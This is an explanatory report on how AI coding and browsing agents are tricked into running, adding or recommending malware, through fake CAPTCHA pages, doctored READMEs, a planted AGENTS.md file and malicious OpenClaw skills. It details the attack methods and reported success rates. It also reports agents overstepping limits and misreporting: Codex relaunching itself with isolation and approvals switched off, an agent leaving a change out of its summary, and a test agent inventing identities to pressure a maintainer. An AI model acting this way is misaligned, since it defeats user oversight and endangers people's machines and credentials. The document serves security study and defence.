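# How AI agents are deceived into installing malware or passing it on to people

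## How AI agents install software, and what it means to deceive one

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, browse the web and edit files on a person's behalf. This work often involves installing software, because almost every program depends on code that somebody else wrote. The agent often chooses, fetches and runs that code before anyone has looked at the command. Criminals have long tricked people into installing malware. In 2025 and 2026 they also began to trick agents into running malware, building it into programs or recommending it to users.

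### From "set up this project" to running code

Suppose a developer copies a project from the internet and tells an agent to set it up. The agent's model can only produce text, so a second program, the harness, gives it tools and runs its commands. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, a list of tools and standing instructions. The model replies with a message to the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a closing message. In Bolin's example, the command prints the project's README, the text file that introduces a project and usually explains how to install it, and this one opens with an install command.

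By then the README's text is in the same prompt as the user's request. Codex marks it as tool output, but a request to set up a project is more or less a request to do what the README describes, so the mark does little to help the agent decide whether to follow the README's instructions.

In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) describe how the agent then reads the documentation and the project's list of requirements, extracts an install command and runs it with the developer's permissions, in an environment that may hold passwords for cloud services and keys to other accounts. Nobody checks whether the name, source or version of the installed package matches what the developer wanted. A developer typing the same command might have paused over an odd spelling, but Bagmar and Saraf did not compare agents with human developers, so it is unclear how often that pause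 helped.

The command fetches a package, a bundle of ready-made code that a program can install and use. Packages are installed by name from a server called a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Companies also run private registries, and an install command can point to one of them, so an unfamiliar address in the command doesn't prove that anything is wrong. A package that a program needs to run is called a dependency, and dependencies bring in dependencies of their own. Zimmermann and colleagues, whom Bagmar and Saraf cite, found that installing an average npm package means trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

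Many packages contain install-time code, which runs during installation. Some popular packages need it to finish their own setup. GitHub, which runs npm, explained in a 2026 post on supply chain attacks that this code also lets attackers steal credentials immediately, without waiting for someone to start the program. npm has since closed most of this route. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), version 12, released in July, runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has allowed them. The change protects only those who have upgraded, and it doesn't apply to Python, where Bagmar and Saraf still describe installation as running arbitrary code. It also doesn't cover the rest of a package's code, which runs when a program loads the package, and an agent that checks whether its setup worked will do that within seconds.

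Timing matters in judging an agent's conduct. An agent catches a danger before install if it avoids or flags the package before any of the package's code can run. If it warns only later, it has flagged the danger after install, and a thief may already have the keys. Bagmar and Saraf count a late warning as a failure, though they allow that it has some value if the package only has a known weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

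Whether a person is asked to approve an installation depends on the harness. OpenAI's documentation for Codex describes a preset that lets the agent edit files and run commands inside the project folder but makes it ask before running anything that needs the network, which would normally include fetching a package from a public registry. Asking may not give much protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, and the rate fell to about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact gap between the testers and the automatic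 check should be treated with some caution, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers' own code was not at risk, but it is plausible that people become less careful after many requests. Since August 2026, the automatic check has been the default for new sessions on most of Claude Code's individual and team plans.

Agents also install skills, which consist mostly of written instructions. In the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads the full instructions and follows them. An agent that uses a stranger's skill is therefore following a stranger's instructions, which can include installing other software first. Attackers used skills for the agent OpenClaw in this way.

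### Deception, injection and software flaws

Social engineering means getting people to do something unsafe by exploiting their trust rather than a technical weakness. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) claims that web-browsing agents inherit the blind spots that make humans vulnerable to such tricks. That is a strong claim, and a definition of deceiving an agent does not need to assume it.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) defines social engineering of an agent as the deliberate use of misleading communication to exploit the agent's responses to social cues, so that it acts outside what its user authorised. A cue is anything that invites the agent to treat a source as credible, a claim as confirmed or a request as binding. The sender may be a person, a script or another agent, and the attempt still counts if the agent refuses. The statement need not be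 false. In one of Boots's examples, a registered research service identifies itself correctly, then claims that being registered entitles it to approve a publication. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) restates the definition and keeps the point that an accurate statement may deceive through what it implies.

Boots also tested whether a cue alone can change an agent's behaviour. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had agreed to help with a limited piece of work, and another agent then pressed it to go further. When the other agent cited the earlier agreement as a reason, unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%, although the agreement and the model's permissions were the same in both versions. This shows that the wording of a request can change what an agent does without adding new evidence, but a test of one small model in two fictional tasks can't establish how often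 this happens in the products people use.

*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scams aimed at personal assistants, uses a narrower definition. The attacker may only converse with the agent through outside messages, and succeeds only if money or sensitive information is lost. This definition suits fraud by chat but would exclude a doctored README, which involves no conversation. Boots's definition therefore fits software better, though applying it takes the small step of counting a file's place in the project's own documentation as a credibility cue. That seems fair, since the file's place there is why the agent acts on it.

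Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. It overlaps with social engineering, and people use the terms loosely. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI, while Boots treats them as separate descriptions that can both fit one message. For software installs, the useful question is whether the text gives the agent an order of its own. A web page that tells any AI reading it to ignore its user and upload files gives such an order. A README that lists the wrong package among a project's requirements contains no hidden order. It makes a false statement where requirements are normally listed, and the agent installs the package because the user asked it to set up the project.

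A false README is also harder to filter out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that early injections could be as simple as a direct command written into a Wikipedia article, but the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering. One of them, reported to OpenAI in 2025, was an email that posed as a follow-up to a meeting and told the assistant that it had full authorisation to process employee records. It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI argues that detecting such a message becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Qu and colleagues, whose work Bagmar and Saraf cite, found a similar difference in coding agents. Under strong defences, explicit malicious instructions never succeeded, but the same payload hidden in documentation that the agent reused succeeded 11.6% to 33.5% of the time.

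Resistance to one kind of attack may not carry over to the other. He and colleagues ran their Chinese-language scams twice, the second time with blunt orders to the agent mixed into the scammer's messages. The success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6, perhaps because the orders exposed the scam. He and colleagues conclude that the two defences are independent abilities. Their tasks involved payments and credentials, so the figures are of limited use for judging installs in particular. Still, a model's good score against injected commands is weak evidence that it will resist a deceptive but plausible README.

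Deceiving an agent also differs from exploiting a software flaw. An exploit uses a defect to make a program behave in ways its makers never intended, and it doesn't require deceiving anyone. In the attack that Bagmar and Saraf study, every program works as designed. The agent follows the documentation, and the install tool fetches what the command specifies. The attacker doesn't break into PyPI or the developer's machine, and the malicious code is hosted on a registry or server elsewhere rather than in the project itself. Real campaigns can combine these methods, and a deceived agent may well end up running an exploit.

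### Where the malware ends up

Most directly, a deceived agent runs the malware itself. It installs a package or executes a command it found on a web page, and the code acts with the user's permissions. The code is often an infostealer, which collects passwords, keys and files and sends them to an attacker. Attackers can also target agents with ClickFix, a deception designed for people that uses a fake error or verification message to get the victim to run a command.

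An agent can also add a malicious package to the dependencies of a project that others install. Everyone who later installs the project receives the malware, even if they have never used an agent, and so does any server that builds the project automatically. The first result can lead to this one because, as Bagmar and Saraf point out, a package that steals credentials lets an attacker move on to every package the victim maintains.

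An agent can also tell a person to install the malware instead of running anything itself. Limits on the agent's own commands don't prevent this, because the person does the installing. A person may also trust the agent's suggestion more than the same words in an unexpected email from a stranger, because the agent is answering a question they asked, in a tool they chose, and they can't see the attacker who supplied the advice. *Are You Sure?* (2026) adds reasons from psychology. People tend to check an automated system's output too little, especially when it saves them effort; fluent and confident answers make a source seem credible; and a conversational manner leads people to apply the rules of trust they use with each other. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of security advice from chatbots, found that people did not easily recognise a compromised chatbot,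 especially when the subject was unfamiliar and the errors were subtle. People often know little about the subject when they install an unknown program.

In each of these cases, the agent unwittingly acts on false information while pursuing its user's task. *Incident Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes a different case, in which the agent did the deceiving. A test agent with open internet access and its provider's misuse filters switched off invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive, and the maintainer refused.

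### Listings, downloads and infections

Reports of these attacks cite large numbers, which may count malicious listings, downloads or infections. A malicious listing is an entry in a registry or a skill marketplace. One attacker can upload hundreds, and some may never attract a user. A download is one transfer of a package. Build servers fetch the same package repeatedly, and security scanners fetch packages to study them. An infection means that the malicious code ran on a machine. A download alone does not prove this, especially on npm, where install scripts are now off by default.

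Figures that Bagmar and Saraf collect show that a package's download count can be far higher than the number of machines it infects. In 2026 attackers got malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python package for connecting programs to language models, downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours, but the number of machines that ran the code could be far lower. Developers who meant to install scikit-learn download a package called sklearn about 1.7 million times a month, but it is a harmless placeholder that tells them to install the right one. The name tdqm, a misspelling of the popular tqdm, appears in more than 960 public lists of requirements, but that figure counts files, including those in copies of projects. Tschacher came closer to counting affected machines by measuring installations of misspelt packages. There were 45,334 in two weeks across three ecosystems, though such a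 total can include the same machine more than once.

A download total also does not show whether a person or an agent ran the install command. Bagmar and Saraf list tracing installs to particular agents as future work.

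## Web pages and local files that told agents to run commands

ClickFix is an attack that criminals designed for people. The victim opens a web page, often on a trusted site that criminals have broken into, and sees what looks like a routine check that the visitor is human. Clicking the check's button copies a command to the clipboard without the victim noticing. The page then lists steps for finishing the check. Following them means opening a window for typed commands, pasting the command and pressing Enter to run it. *AI ClickFix*, a post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, mentions versions for Windows, macOS and Linux.

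Because the victim runs the command, the computer is unlikely to treat it differently from anything else the user types. An agent that sees the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard can run the command in the same way.

### A fake check addressed to a computer

Rehberger tried this on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and presented the result at a workshop in San Francisco on 15 May 2025. The model was operating a desktop computer. Rehberger's page had a button that copied a command and then displayed steps for running it. Claude clicked the button, opened the command window, pasted the command and ran it, which fetched a script from Rehberger's own site and executed it. He also tried other versions, including one that displayed the command and asked the agent to type it, and he reports that pretty much all of them worked.

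Claude sometimes refused. The refusals almost disappeared after Rehberger changed the page to ask whether the visitor was a computer and reworded the button so that it no longer sounded like part of a check. He suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude to hand checks for humans over to its user, and that the new wording no longer looked like such a check. If he is right, the earlier refusals came from a rule about a familiar kind of web page, not from a judgement that a stranger's page should not ask Claude to run a command. That would explain why such a small change nearly ended the refusals.

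Rehberger changed two things at once and doesn't say how many attempts were made, so nobody can tell from the demonstration which change mattered or how much. The result is also dated, since Anthropic has replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet several times. The possible explanation may still be relevant to the later cases, because a model can learn to recognise one version of a trick without learning what makes it dangerous.

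### PromptFix and the aim of helping quickly

In August 2025 Guardio, a company that sells protection against online scams, tested Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an agent that clicks links and carries out tasks. Guardio's *Scamlexity* calls one of the attacks PromptFix. In the scenario, a scammer posing as a doctor's office sends a patient a link to blood test results, and the patient asks the agent to deal with it. The link leads to a page with a CAPTCHA checkbox. Text on the page that the agent reads but a person can't see says that an AI may complete the check for its user. Comet clicked a button on the page and downloaded a file.

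Guardio made the file harmless and says it could just as easily have been malware. The agent could have downloaded malware the same way, but a program usually has to be opened before it can do anything, and operating systems normally ask the user before running one from the internet. PromptFix got an agent only to download a file, whereas Rehberger's page got one to run a command.

Guardio's explanation of why PromptFix worked has had more influence than the experiment itself. Guardio argues that older injections try to confuse a model into obeying, whereas PromptFix appeals to the agent's basic aim of helping its user quickly, completely and without hesitation. The check stood between the agent and the test results, and the hidden text offered a way past it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. The hidden text also told the agent to click, and the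 agent may have just followed that instruction. Guardio reports no version with the instruction alone for comparison. Boots's experiment with Qwen3-4B did include such a comparison.

Guardio told The Hacker News that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode. The file could do less harm there because it went to a virtual computer run by OpenAI and never reached the user's own machine.

Guardio gives no success rate for PromptFix, and results varied in another of its tests. When it sent Comet to a fake shop several times to buy a watch, the browser sometimes became suspicious, sometimes asked the user to finish the purchase and sometimes handed over the card details unprompted. A single successful run doesn't show whether an agent is fooled nearly always or only occasionally. An attacker may not need a high success rate, though. Guardio warned that scammers can use the same models as their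 victims and rehearse a scam until it works. It later tried this itself, and NJIT's *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* reports that Comet fell for the resulting scam in under four minutes. That scam was designed to steal login details, not to install anything.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, now lists these attacks as *AI Agent Clickbait* in ATLAS, its catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It defines the technique as "deceptive web content designed to bait Computer-Using AI agents or AI web browsers" into unintended actions, such as clicking buttons, copying code or going to particular pages. MITRE says a successful attack can lead the agent to copy malicious code and run it on the user's operating system. According to Zenity, a security company that contributed to ATLAS, the technique was added in the first update of 2026. A copy of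 the entry at PromptRiskDB grades it as "demonstrated", which is consistent with the work of Rehberger and Guardio.

### A security review that ran the malware

Software documentation often has a legitimate reason to tell readers to run commands, and in 2026 several researchers used it to deceive coding agents. For example, eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration published in June by 0DIN, a team at Mozilla. Routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a program that gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

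The "Friendly Fire" attack of July 2026 targeted an agent during security testing, when it ought to have been at its most suspicious. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of how quickly governments and companies are adopting AI, took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic coordinates. They added a malicious program disguised as part of a security checker and recommended the checker in the project's README. Then they asked an agent to test the project's security. The agent read the README, inspected the checker, decided that it was safe and useful for the review, and ran it without asking the user.

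Milanov and Khlaaf's attack worked in Claude Code with three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and in Codex with GPT-5.5. They developed it against Sonnet 4.6 alone and did not need to adapt it for the others. Their only change to the standard setup was to let an automatic check decide which commands needed a person's approval. Anthropic's good results for Claude Code's check are consistent with Friendly Fire, because Anthropic tested the check on plainly dangerous commands, while the command in the geopy copy looked like part of the job.

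In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original geopy, and in some runs Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match the source code supplied with it. Both models still ran the program, so better detection alone might not have stopped them from running it. A person hired to review the project would probably have reported an unexplained program as the top finding.

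Milanov and Khlaaf also asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether they saw any attempts at prompt injection in the code, and neither did. Asking about prompt injection may have been the wrong question, since the README made a false claim about a tool but gave no order unrelated to the task. Milanov and Khlaaf contrast this with jqwik, a testing library whose maintainer had added a blunt instruction telling AI agents to delete its tests and code. Claude Code detected that instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

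Friendly Fire demonstrates an attack but reports no success rate. The AI Now Institute says only that it repeated the attack numerous times, with success. This shows that each of the four models can fail in this way, but not how often they do. The wording of the request may also matter, because "security testing" can reasonably include running a project's own tools. A request to read the code and run nothing might have ended differently.

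Anthropic's and OpenAI's disclosure policies do not cover this kind of attack. The AI Now Institute contacted both companies anyway and offered to help them reproduce the findings, but its account of the disclosure mentions no reply.

From this the AI Now Institute draws the sweeping conclusion that nobody can fix the problem in the model itself, because models cannot separate untrusted data from safe instructions. It therefore advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. It also has little faith in human approval, because people tire of being asked. Roey Eliyahu, who runs Salt Security, told ITPro that Friendly Fire was one of four documented attacks in two months with the same underlying condition, in which untrusted text reaches an agent that can run commands.

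The claim that no model could ever be good enough goes beyond the evidence, since an attack's success against four models doesn't establish what later training might achieve. The advice is easier to defend, but anyone who followed it strictly would have to give up most uses of coding agents, because nearly every project includes text and code by strangers. Security review is one of the few jobs where little is lost by following it, because an agent can do much of the work by reading, and any code that must be run can be run on a disposable machine that holds no passwords. The AI Now Institute fairly objects that such isolation can also have flaws, although Friendly Fire did not try to break out of any isolated machine.

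### The instruction file in the Downloads folder

Up to this point researchers had set up every attack themselves. On 22 October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported one from a customer's computer. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, its monitoring software had stopped a coding agent mid-session from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious. Company researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet looked for the source of the instruction and found a file named AGENTS.md in the customer's Downloads folder.

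AGENTS.md is a plain text file of standing instructions that developers write for coding agents, such as how to run a project's tests. Codex reads it at the start of a session. The AGENTS.md file in this case looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it listed installing function-color as a step to complete before the user's task. Sinisa Markovic reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) that a short request to install a package is refused, so the ordinary notes around the request seem to have made compliance more likely.

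The monitoring software prevented any of the package's code from running, but the agent was following the instruction. The case is therefore a real-world attack with one known target and no known infection.

Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security's theory is that a web page put it there, since a page can start a download without a click and choose the file's name and contents. Weizman and Samet built such a page, and the news site BleepingComputer tried it. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026), Marc David's comparison of the published accounts, reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a notice, while Brave asked first. This makes the theory credible, but it is not evidence of what happened on the customer's machine.

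David writes that the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but also that the planted file relied on a macOS utility. The attacker may have had another version of the malware or made a mistake. Either way, it is unclear how much harm the package would have done on that computer.

The attack also depends on somebody starting an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they have just saved. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent there, and the news site VPNLab adds in *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) that Claude Code alone accounted for more than 1,300 such sessions. The customers appear to be companies, and a company may count towards that half if only one employee does this. The figure therefore doesn't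 measure how often an ordinary developer does it.

### How often the planted file worked

Weizman and Samet then tested Codex in an isolated virtual machine by opening it in a folder with the attacker's file and giving it a task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its settings and then installed the package that the file named. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would have run the attacker's command again, whatever project the user opened.

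When Codex's isolation blocked its access to the network, Codex started a second copy of itself with the isolation and approval requests switched off. David writes that the file instructed Codex to do this, while Patrick Cornelißen, in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), quotes Forever Security's remark that the model wrote the setting itself. Both can be true, since the model has to write any command it runs. It would be more worrying if the file had not contained that instruction, because the agent would then have removed a safeguard on its own to finish an installation.

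Weizman and Samet wrote their own file for Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. The attack that worked installed no package, but got Claude Code to change a setting so that its requests went to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's. Each request carried the user's login token, which keeps the user signed in. Cornelißen reports that the researchers used a captured token to access Anthropic's real service as the user. Claude Code normally asks a person before making such a change and often refuses, but it made the change in about half of the attempts. In about a fifth, the researchers also got their own commands to run in the same session.

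The figures of 90% for Codex and 50% for Claude Code can't be compared directly, because a criminal wrote one file and researchers wrote the other, and the two files asked for different things. Forever Security also sells monitoring for AI agents, as Cornelißen points out, so it benefits if the danger looks large. The Codex result is still strong evidence that the file found on the customer's computer would usually have worked on the agent it was written for.

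Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University made a broader measurement using issues, the bug reports and requests that people post on a software project's page. According to Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026), they turned six issues from two real projects into 696 malicious variants, and 79% of the attacks succeeded. Because the variants all come from six issues, they are less varied than the total suggests. Still, the success rate is calculated from a known set of attacks, which Friendly Fire and the two 2025 demonstrations lack. An injected issue title also played a part in the Cline incident, which has its own section below.

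### Why an instruction file is hard to distrust

An agent reads a README in the course of a task, but it reads an instruction file earlier and gives it more authority. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited by David, Codex reads these files before doing any work. In *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (July 2026), Waizman found that when Codex runs without a person present, it can carry out instructions from AGENTS.md before it turns to the user's request. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md for the same purpose, and since September 2026 it has read AGENTS.md where there is no CLAUDE.md. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code also looks in the folders above the current one, so a file in Downloads can affect a session in any folder inside Downloads.

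The model therefore reads the file as part of its standing instructions. MITRE's catalogue has a separate entry for roughly this kind of attack, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers malicious content placed on a victim's system for an agent's tools to retrieve. The Downloads case fits this entry only loosely, because the harness loads such files automatically and no tool had to retrieve the file.

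The file's text doesn't reveal the attack either. Legitimate instruction files often include steps for installing tools before the agent starts work, and an agent that refused every such step would be of little use. A malicious file may differ from a legitimate one only in the name of a package, and the name doesn't show what the package does.

The agent usually can't tell who wrote the file. Weizman and Samet explain that obeying such a file assumes the developer controls the project folder, has looked at the file there and can trust it from then on. That assumption fails in Downloads. Markovic notes that Codex obeys an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. The user's one-time approval of the folder then also covers files that arrive later from somewhere else.

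The assumption did not always hold even for proper projects. A project copied from the internet comes with an instruction file by whoever wrote the project, and a package can also create one. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (April 2026) describes a malicious dependency that recognised when it was running under Codex and created an AGENTS.md file. Codex followed the file's instructions, inserted a long delay into the developer's program and left the change out of its summary. The developer could have read every file in the project the day before and found nothing wrong, because the dependency had not yet created AGENTS.md.

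There are some signs that agents place extra trust in instruction files. The AI Now Institute got variations of Friendly Fire to work through these files and suspects that agents treat them leniently even when they come from an untrusted project. It also points to security engineers who used a CLAUDE.md file to overcome Claude Code's usual refusal to help break into a login system. However, Claude Code rejected Forever Security's file about half the time, even though the file was where Claude Code expects to find its instructions.

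Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the file is working as designed, just as a browser is when it displays a fraudulent page. Neither company commented on the research, according to VPNLab, and both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Following that advice would have prevented the Downloads attack, but it doesn't protect against a malicious file inside a project.

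The comparison with browsers is also less reassuring than Forever Security makes it sound. Browser makers added warnings about fraudulent pages, even though displaying pages is what browsers do. Windows and macOS mark files that came from the internet, and a harness could check for that mark before following an instruction file. It could also ask the user again when a new instruction file appears, but that would add to the requests that people already approve out of habit.

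A harness could also limit what the file can authorise, whoever wrote it. A project can reasonably decide how its tests are run, but it has much less claim to change the agent's own settings, switch off its approval requests or redirect its traffic. Claude Code already has a limit of this kind, since it requires approval before changing where its traffic goes. Such a limit would have interfered with the attack on Codex, which began with a change to the settings. It would do less against a file that only told the agent to install one more package, because legitimate projects routinely require that.

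## OpenClaw skills that asked users to install a fake prerequisite

Unlike the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which may have arrived without anyone asking for it, a skill is usually something the user wants. In early 2026 criminals took advantage of this to reach users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant on its user's own computer. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) explains that OpenClaw can run commands, change files and send requests over the network, so a bad instruction can affect the whole machine unless the user has isolated the agent. People also connect it to their email, WhatsApp, calendars and notes, according to the security company Koi (2026). Early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot, because its creator, Peter Steinberger, renamed it twice.

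Most users get their skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. In the last days of January, attackers began to publish skills there that supposedly needed another program before they would work. The other program was malware. (Criminals also made fake installers for OpenClaw itself, which people found through search and which belong with the search cases below.)

### From a missing tool to a stolen password

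The security company Trend Micro traced one of these skills from start to finish on a Mac. The skill's instructions open with a notice that the user must first install a command-line tool for OpenClaw, and include a link to it. The tool is fake, but the request looks ordinary because many legitimate skills depend on other programs.

If OpenClaw's model follows the notice, the agent opens the linked page and fetches the installation instructions. These include a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server, encoded so that a reader can't easily see what it does. The agent can run the command itself or ask the user to install the program.

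The attack still needs the user to override macOS's security check, which rejected the program when Trend Micro examined it because no registered developer had signed it. If the user does so, a fake dialog box asks for the Mac's password. Another prompt asks for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager, and Trend Micro points out that OpenClaw users may already have given that permission.

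The program is a version of Atomic, an infostealer that its makers rent to other criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month, according to Koi. It collects the Mac's password, the passwords and keys in Apple's keychain, the user's notes, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, and documents from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, then sends it all to the attacker in an archive. Trend Micro noticed that this version did not take the settings files where people often keep their keys for language models. This is odd for a campaign aimed at the users of an AI agent, and it suggests that the criminals reused an existing product without adapting it much.

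Harnesses ask for a person's approval as a safeguard, but in this attack a criminal wrote the prompt, which asks for the user's password. The user is expecting prompts because an installation is under way, possibly started by their own assistant. Someone who only asked for a summary of a YouTube video has little reason to suspect that the password is going to a stranger.

Windows users got different malware. Koi found that the skills sent them to a password-protected archive containing a trojan that can record what they type. The password, which the instructions included, kept antivirus programs from looking inside the archive.

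### Whether the agent went along

In Trend Micro's tests, the outcome depended on which model OpenClaw used. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped the installation without a scanner or a person having to step in. With GPT-4o, the agent could install the skill silently, or it kept prompting the user to install a "driver". The deception was apparently the same for both models, so the difference seems to lie in how each model interpreted it.

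Trend Micro does not give the number of attempts or say how often GPT-4o chose each course, so the difference between the models can't be quantified. The models are also from different generations, as GPT-4o came out about a year and a half before Opus 4.5. For both reasons, the comparison shows very little about whether Anthropic's models are more careful than OpenAI's.

Trend Micro attributes the refusal to Opus 4.5 being the more advanced model. General ability is probably part of the explanation, but greater ability also helps the attacker unless the model has learned when to distrust a request. Trend Micro observes that a model intelligent enough to run the tool, but not suspicious of outside links, can carry out the attacker's command without any help from the user. A weaker model might have failed to complete the installation.

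Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test on current ones. The closest later evidence is the Friendly Fire attack, which used a different deception and fooled two models newer than Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5's refusal is good evidence that a model can recognise a fake prerequisite, but much weaker evidence that Opus 4.5 or its successors would recognise a better disguise.

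When GPT-4o installed the fake prerequisite silently, the user would have had no chance to object until the password box appeared. When it repeatedly prompted the user to install it, they could have refused, but each request would have come from their own assistant, and the task they cared about would have waited until they agreed. Trend Micro describes this as using the AI as a "trusted intermediary" to trick people. An agent that passes on a request may also shorten it, leaving out the unfamiliar address or unreadable command that might have put the person on guard.

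Much of the campaign's text was addressed to people, which only partly supports Trend Micro's account of a shift from deceiving people to manipulating agents. Koi quotes instructions that tell Mac users to copy a script and paste it into the command window, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) calls the method ClawHub's version of ClickFix. Both the agent that loads a skill and a person who looks at its marketplace page can read its instructions, and the attacker profits if either follows them. The campaign shows that criminals placed deceptive instructions where agents would read them, but it is unknown how many agents acted on them outside a laboratory.

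Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a later ClawHub skill that installed nothing but made money from the agent's position as a go-between. It posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. The skill's instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and always to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The result looked to the user like advice from their own assistant.

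### How many skills were malicious

At the start of February 2026, Koi's researcher Oren Yomtov and his OpenClaw agent reviewed all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 to be malicious. Koi's report is written in the agent's voice, but Yomtov checked every finding. Of the 341 skills, 335 used nearly identical fake prerequisites and appeared to come from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The campaign used Atomic only on Macs, though news reports often associate it with all 335 skills. Many of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools or YouTube utilities, and 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's.

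The other six skills worked differently. Three demanded a fake authentication tool, and one posed as a weather tool while sending the agent's saved credentials to an outside address. The remaining two offered a working search of Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, but using the search as intended opened a back door hidden deep in the code. An agent that had learned to distrust prerequisites would have had no reason to reject those two unless it also read the code.

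Trend Micro's 39 skills overlap heavily with Koi's 341, so the two figures can't be added together. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 skills from seven accounts, but one account had published 354 of them, including 28 copies of the same fake updater under slightly different names. VirusTotal attributed 314 malicious skills to that account at about the same time. These totals therefore mostly reflect how often one publisher uploaded skills. They also depend on what each source counts. OpenSourceMalware's 386 include at least one skill that its own table marks as not malicious.

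An academic audit, *ClawdPwned*, found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or about 2%, compared with 12% in Koi's audit. Timing may explain much of the difference. ClawHub had about 300 more skills when Koi examined it, and the busiest account uploaded roughly that many in a few days, so *ClawdPwned* probably covers the marketplace before most of those uploads. *ClawdPwned* also used broader criteria and counted, for example, a shopping skill that collects full card details. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate by the security company Bitdefender, that about 17% of the skills it analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks were malicious.

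Later totals are larger because there were more skills to examine. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, some of which pretended to scan other skills for malware. The marketplace had by then grown past 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to under 8%. Trend Micro counted more than 2,200 malicious skills on GitHub. Live in the Future reports that in the summer the security company ESET had scanned nearly 900,000 different skills and found over 3,000 malicious ones, about a third of one percent. These shares don't measure the risk to a particular user, which depends on the skills they choose.

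Nobody has published a count of victims. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account and says its skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub, but the account had 354 skills, so they averaged about 20 downloads each. Downloading a skill only copies its instructions, and the malware arrives only if an agent or a person follows them. On a Mac, the user also had to type in a password before the theft was complete. The number of machines infected through this account was therefore probably well below 7,000, although copies of the skills also circulated on other sites.

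### Scanning a file that contains no malware

ClawHub was slow to respond at first. OpenSourceMalware tried several times to reach Steinberger and the marketplace's administrators by email and social media, but most of the skills were still available in ClawHub's public GitHub repository when OpenSourceMalware updated its report on 3 February. ClawHub took down the 39 skills that Trend Micro studied, but their code remained in the repository, and Trend Micro also found the malicious skills on other skill sites.

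The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that later that month OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a Google service that checks files with many antivirus programs, would scan every skill published on ClawHub. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a digital fingerprint of the skill's files and looks it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has not analysed those files before, ClawHub sends it the whole package, and a language model reads the instructions and scripts and summarises what they would do. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the verdict is benign, adds a warning if it is suspicious and blocks the download if it is malicious. It repeats the scan every day.

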